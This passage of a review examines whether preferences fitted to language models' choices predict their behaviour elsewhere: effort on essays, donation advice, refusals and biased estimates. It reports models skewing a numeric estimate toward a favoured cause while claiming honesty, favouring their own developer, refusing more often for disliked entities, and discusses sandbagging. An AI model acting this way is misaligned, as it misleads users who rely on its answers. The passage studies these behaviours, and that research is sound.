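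Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single utility with noise can account for the choices. Their test rules out models in which every option has the same kind of noise, including Bradley–Terry, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which gives each outcome its own σ. Suppose that A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0 and −0.2, and that σ is 0.5 for A and B but 2 for C. The model will choose A over B 92 per cent of the time and B over C 54 per cent, but A over C only 72 per cent. This violates the condition although there is only one ranking. A majority cycle would be stronger evidence, because unequal noise cannot produce one. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

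They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, and so its own ranking of the options, and its own share of the choices. They report that the mixture predicted held-out choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model did. The estimated effective number of rankings varied widely. For the car dilemmas, it was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for human participants. The higher estimates are less reliable, because in simulations the method became less accurate with five rankings. In 8 of the 28 combinations of language model and task, one ranking was enough. Since those language models also violated the transitivity condition, their inconsistency must come from something else, such as comparing options on different attributes or noise that is correlated between options.

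Chawla and colleagues suggest that the rankings reflect the many authors and raters whose views went into training. But the method also found several rankings in tasks with a correct answer. OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.9 for city populations, and Qwen 2.5 14B had 4.5 for half-lives. These rankings presumably don't reflect different values. The models may use different clues on different occasions, such as a city's fame or its state. Several rankings of people in a car dilemma could likewise come from different ways of reading the question.

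The fitted model can also draw a new ranking for every comparison, so no two choices in the data are known to come from the same ranking. The mixture is therefore a compact description of how often each option wins, and other descriptions might fit equally well. Researchers could learn more by asking for several choices in one conversation. If the language model settles on one ranking at the start, its choices within a conversation should form few cycles, even when choices pooled from many conversations form many. But its earlier answers could also make it stay consistent, so it would be better to ask for all the choices at once and vary their order.

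## Whether fitted utilities predict what language models do elsewhere

Researchers who fit utilities to a language model's choices usually test them on more choices of the same kind. But if a preference is an internal state that causes choices, as the mental reading holds, it should affect other behaviour too. A model that would rather save 60 giant pandas than one cockroach might write a better essay when the prize is saving the pandas. It might also keep trying longer when a payment to a panda charity fails, refuse less often to help that charity, or recommend it to a user. A utility function that predicts none of this can still summarize the choices accurately, but there is less reason to say it describes the model's goals.

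### Working for an outcome

Psychologists often measure how much an animal values something by making the animal work for it. In a progressive-ratio schedule, which William Hodos introduced in 1961, a rat has to press a lever more times for each reward than for the last, and the experimenter records when it gives up. Welfare researchers use similar tests to find out what captive animals need. Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001), for example, had farmed mink push weighted doors to reach different resources, and the mink worked hardest for a pool of water.

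These tests assume that the animal weighs the reward against the work. If U is how much better the reward is than going without, the animal should choose the effort e that maximizes

P(success given e) × U − cost of e.

Suppose effort e runs from 0 to 1, the chance of success equals e, and the effort itself lowers utility by 2e². The best effort is then U/4, so an animal works twice as hard for a reward worth 2 as for one worth 1. If effort didn't lower utility, the animal should make a full effort for both. If U is negative, because success would make things worse, it should make no effort at all.

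### Essays for giant pandas

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of seven language models, separately for four kinds of outcome: lives saved grouped by religion, lives saved grouped by animal species, lives saved grouped by country, and political policies. The fits predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

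The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which was from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which could not see the outcome, judged which entry was better or declared a tie.

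Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner. The table shows how often the first entry in each comparison won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | Win rate of first entry | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try hard against not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
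| High-utility outcome against an ordinary good cause | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The first row doesn't rule out a small effect of utility. But even at the top of its interval, 53.6 per cent, that effect would be about an eighth as large, in log odds, as the effect of telling the model to try hard. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the high-utility outcome.

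The other comparisons test simpler explanations of this null result. When the prompt told models to try hard, with the prize fixed as healthcare at a children's hospital, their work improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, which shows that the test can detect the effect of a small change in wording. Naming a harmful outcome as the prize made the work worse, so the prize named in the prompt can affect the work.

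The last row checks whether both entries in each pair were already as good as the model could make them. The "ordinary good cause" is the children's hospital prompt without the instruction to try hard. Adding that instruction improved the work, but replacing the hospital with a high-utility outcome did not.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes in each pair were too similar in utility to show an effect. A larger utility gap did not reliably raise the high-utility entry's chance of winning. Each extra unit of the gap multiplied its odds by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

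### Belief, limits and free effort

The models may not have believed that anyone would fund the outcome. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman replies that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same prompts and did change the work. He adds that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion and much more often treated the offer as real. The reasoning is better evidence of belief, because the harmful outcomes could have changed the work even if the models didn't believe the offer. For example, a model trained to avoid helping with bioweapons might write a worse essay after reading about them even if it thought the competition was fictional.

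A test of incentives also needs a task on which the model could do better. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* found that a strongly worded instruction to try hard did not improve scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, apparently because models already do their best on them. A preferred outcome was therefore unlikely to raise those scores, so the experiment used writing tasks.

Even in the writing tasks, the instruction to try hard may have changed how the models interpreted the request. It made incident reports about 66 words longer and essays about 17 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. A model may put full effort into a plain essay because it interpreted the request as asking for one. The results therefore show that the quality of the work can vary, but not that differences in motivation cause the variation.

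The formula for effort suggests another explanation. A person who writes a better essay gives up time and gets tired, but it is not clear that a language model gives up anything by writing better. If it doesn't, it should make a full effort for any outcome that is better than nothing. In three of the four groups, every outcome was one or more lives saved, so the comparison was mostly between good outcomes and better ones. A model that cared about all of them could have worked equally hard for each.

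On this explanation, only outcomes that the model thinks worse than nothing should reduce its effort, and the harmful outcomes did reduce the quality of the work. The policy group, which included bans and punishments that the models ranked very low, provides weaker evidence. The high-utility entries won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps. Ackerman traces this result to the policy group and attributes it to worse work for low-utility policies, not better work for high-utility ones. But the effect of the utility gap was not significant within the policy group as a whole.

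Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and treated them separately from the fitted utilities. But a model would presumably rank funding for bioweapons at the bottom of any list. Researchers could include such outcomes in the fit, along with "nothing happens" to mark zero utility. If the quality of the model's work fell steadily as utility dropped below zero, the fitted utilities would predict effort after all, though only for bad outcomes. If quality fell only for the kinds of harm covered by safety training, a trained response would be the better explanation.

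The experiment also has no human comparison. Someone who would rather save a thousand strangers than one might still write much the same essay about bike lanes whichever outcome was the prize. When a reader asked about a human baseline, Ackerman agreed that one would be useful but said it was outside the project's scope and budget.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

A rat at a lever has learned from experience that pressing brings food, and it eats the food. The language model has only a sentence promising that a sponsor will help somebody else, and it never finds out whether it won. Each press also takes the rat time and energy. Nobody can tell a rat in words to press harder, whereas a language model's training makes it respond to almost any instruction about how to work.

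A closer equivalent would require the model to do something it seems to avoid. Wang and colleagues found that many models choose the shorter version of a tedious task. An experimenter could offer to fund one more unit of an outcome for every ten temperatures the model converts, then raise the requirement to twenty, forty and so on, letting the model stop at any time. If the model stopped later for outcomes with higher fitted utilities, the result would be much like the rat's. The task should stay the same throughout because, as Ackerman points out, when models say how much they like different tasks, they may partly be predicting how well they would do them.

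### Advice, refusals and a reading test

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour. They asked five models to compare 72 entities that a user might donate to, and used each model's answers to rank the entities. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' advice correlated with their rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

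These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers measured preference by asking which entity has "the most positive impact on the world". A user who asks where to donate is asking nearly the same question, and the prompt about dividing the money told the model to give more to "more useful" entities. The results show that the models judge the entities consistently, which matters to anyone who takes their advice. But a model that had learned which charities people admire, without wanting any of them to prosper, would give the same advice.

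The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse more often for some entities than for others. The researchers repeated each question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts for the entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Across individual pairs, the two entities' rankings accounted for 5 to 31 per cent of the variation in the number of attempts.

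Controversy could explain some of this, because a model may rank a controversial entity low and also decline to take sides about it. Consistent with this, three of the models cited neutrality in 27 to 30 per cent of refusals involving their least-preferred entities but only 1 to 2 per cent of those involving their favourites. Comparing entities that are equally controversial but differently ranked would help separate the two explanations.

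The test closest to Zhou and Ackerman's used yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the entity higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed the opposite pattern, but it was significant in only one of two sets of questions. Two showed no relationship.

The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rises with rank, and the rise itself was small. In that model, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least-preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The same change in log odds would move a win rate from 50 to just under 52 per cent. An effect of that size would fit within Zhou and Ackerman's interval, so the two studies hardly disagree on performance, though the comparison is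 rough because writing quality and accuracy are different measures.

The reading test also left little room for effort, because the models answered "True" or "False" with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. The small differences in accuracy could have come from the entities' names. If a name made a model slightly more likely to answer "True", that would change its accuracy without changing how hard it tried.

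On longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect of the models' preferences. They tested only each model's five favourite and five least-favourite entities, and warn that they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs a task done, or that the preferences may be learned associations with little influence on behaviour. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

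Their results are also correlational, so they do not show that the preference causes the behaviour. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, came closer to a causal test by changing the preference itself. They asked GPT-4o to write either "GPT" or "Gemini" next to positive and negative words. It favoured GPT on 94 per cent of items when told that it was ChatGPT, and on 0.2 per cent when told that it was Gemini. A fixed liking for one of the names could not produce this reversal. They also report self-preference when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies. Researchers could test effort the same way, by changing a model's identity and seeing whether it works harder for its new company.

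### Biased estimates and money transfers

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which a model's values affect its answers against the user's wishes. In one test, the user asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised down to 36 million, while repeatedly stating that its estimate was honest.

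In another test, the user was thinking of investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on the wording, when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was one of five others. For GPT-5.5, naming OpenAI changed the probability by at most about 1 point. The researchers infer Claude's preference for Anthropic partly from biases like this one, so this result is not independent evidence that a preference measured elsewhere predicts the bias.

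A test with leisure activities avoids this problem. The researchers first asked models how much they liked various activities. In separate conversations, users asked the models to pick one of two activities at random, as a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred. Their preferences therefore carried over to choices that should have been random, though the models were still choosing between the same activities.

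In an exploratory experiment reported in an appendix, Betley and colleagues gave models a money transfer to complete and found that the models put more effort into it when they favoured the recipient. Unlike the essay experiment, this suggests that models can work harder for an outcome they prefer.

### Why the results differ

The recipient is part of the transfer task, but the prize in the essay competition is unrelated to the essay. A model that works to complete a payment is in effect deciding whether this recipient should get the money, so its effort is close to a choice. In the essay competition, a preference about pandas would show only if it affected how the model wrote about bike lanes. The model was also told to focus solely on the essay topic, which it could take as an instruction to disregard the prize.

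The giraffe estimate is similarly direct, because it is clear which numbers help the good cause and the model only has to write one of them. It is not clear what would make an essay win. This difference may explain why a promised donation can change an estimate by millions without making an essay any better.

Caution may also affect how hard a model tries to complete a transfer. If a payment to a dubious organization runs into difficulty, a sensible assistant might stop and ask the user. The model would then give up sooner on recipients it disliked without trying harder for those it liked. To test this, researchers would need to compare both groups with a neutral recipient. An effect limited to disliked recipients would match the essay experiment, in which harmful outcomes made the work worse but preferred ones did not make it better.

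A measure of preference should also predict behaviour better when the two are closely matched. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that studies which found a gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour relied on broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people. People's stated intentions to do a particular thing predict their behaviour much better. Slama and colleagues' question about positive impact closely matches a request for donation advice, and favouring a recipient is fairly close to working to get it paid. A preference for saving lives in one country over another is much further from the quality of a translation.

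Fitted preferences can differ even when both sets are estimated from choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off decisions with those estimated from strategic games. Every model gave a high weight to the environment in the one-off decisions, but the weight was much lower in the games. The models also put less weight on their partner's payoff in the games. Someone who used the weights from the one-off decisions to predict play in the games would expect too much generosity.

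### Goals and welfare

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods do not find desires that motivate models the way equivalent preferences might motivate living creatures, so preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. For example, if a model's ranking of nationalities doesn't affect how well it translates, users are unlikely to get worse translations because of it. The result also gives some reason to doubt that models will deliberately underperform, or *sandbag*, on ordinary writing tasks to bring about outcomes they rank highly.

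But a preference can do harm without motivating any effort. A model that ranks lives by nationality could act on that ranking if someone asked it to decide which patients to treat first, since this is the same kind of choice used to fit the utilities. The donation advice and the giraffe estimates show that a model's values can shape its answers even when users never asked for its opinion. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the latest frontier models, because of the cost, and they recommend continued monitoring.

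The positive results also need careful interpretation. Slama and colleagues state that they did not measure sandbagging directly, and they write in their original paper that the effects probably reflect associations learned in training rather than the pursuit of goals. Working harder on a payment to a favoured recipient is not evidence that a model plans to help that recipient by other means. Stronger evidence would be a model finding a new way to help the recipient when the usual one was blocked, especially if it had to give up something else to do so.

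Ackerman argues that preferences with no effect on behaviour should not count as evidence of emotions or of experiences that feel good or bad. He thinks the default assumption should be that models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them, though he does not claim to have proved that they lack them. His argument has some force against inferring feelings from a consistent set of choices, because that inference relies on an analogy with animals, which do work to get what they prefer.

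The absence of extra effort is weaker evidence that models have no feelings. Effort measures wanting, and an agent could enjoy something without working for it. The outcomes in the essay experiment also affected people and animals rather than the model, so they reveal little about whether anything is good or bad for the model. Wang and colleagues' experiments with tasks are closer to that question, but they define a preference as a disposition to choose, which leaves open whether the model feels anything. The choices might already matter morally if welfare requires only such dispositions, but if it requires pleasure or suffering, even a model that worked hard for an outcome would not have shown that it has either.
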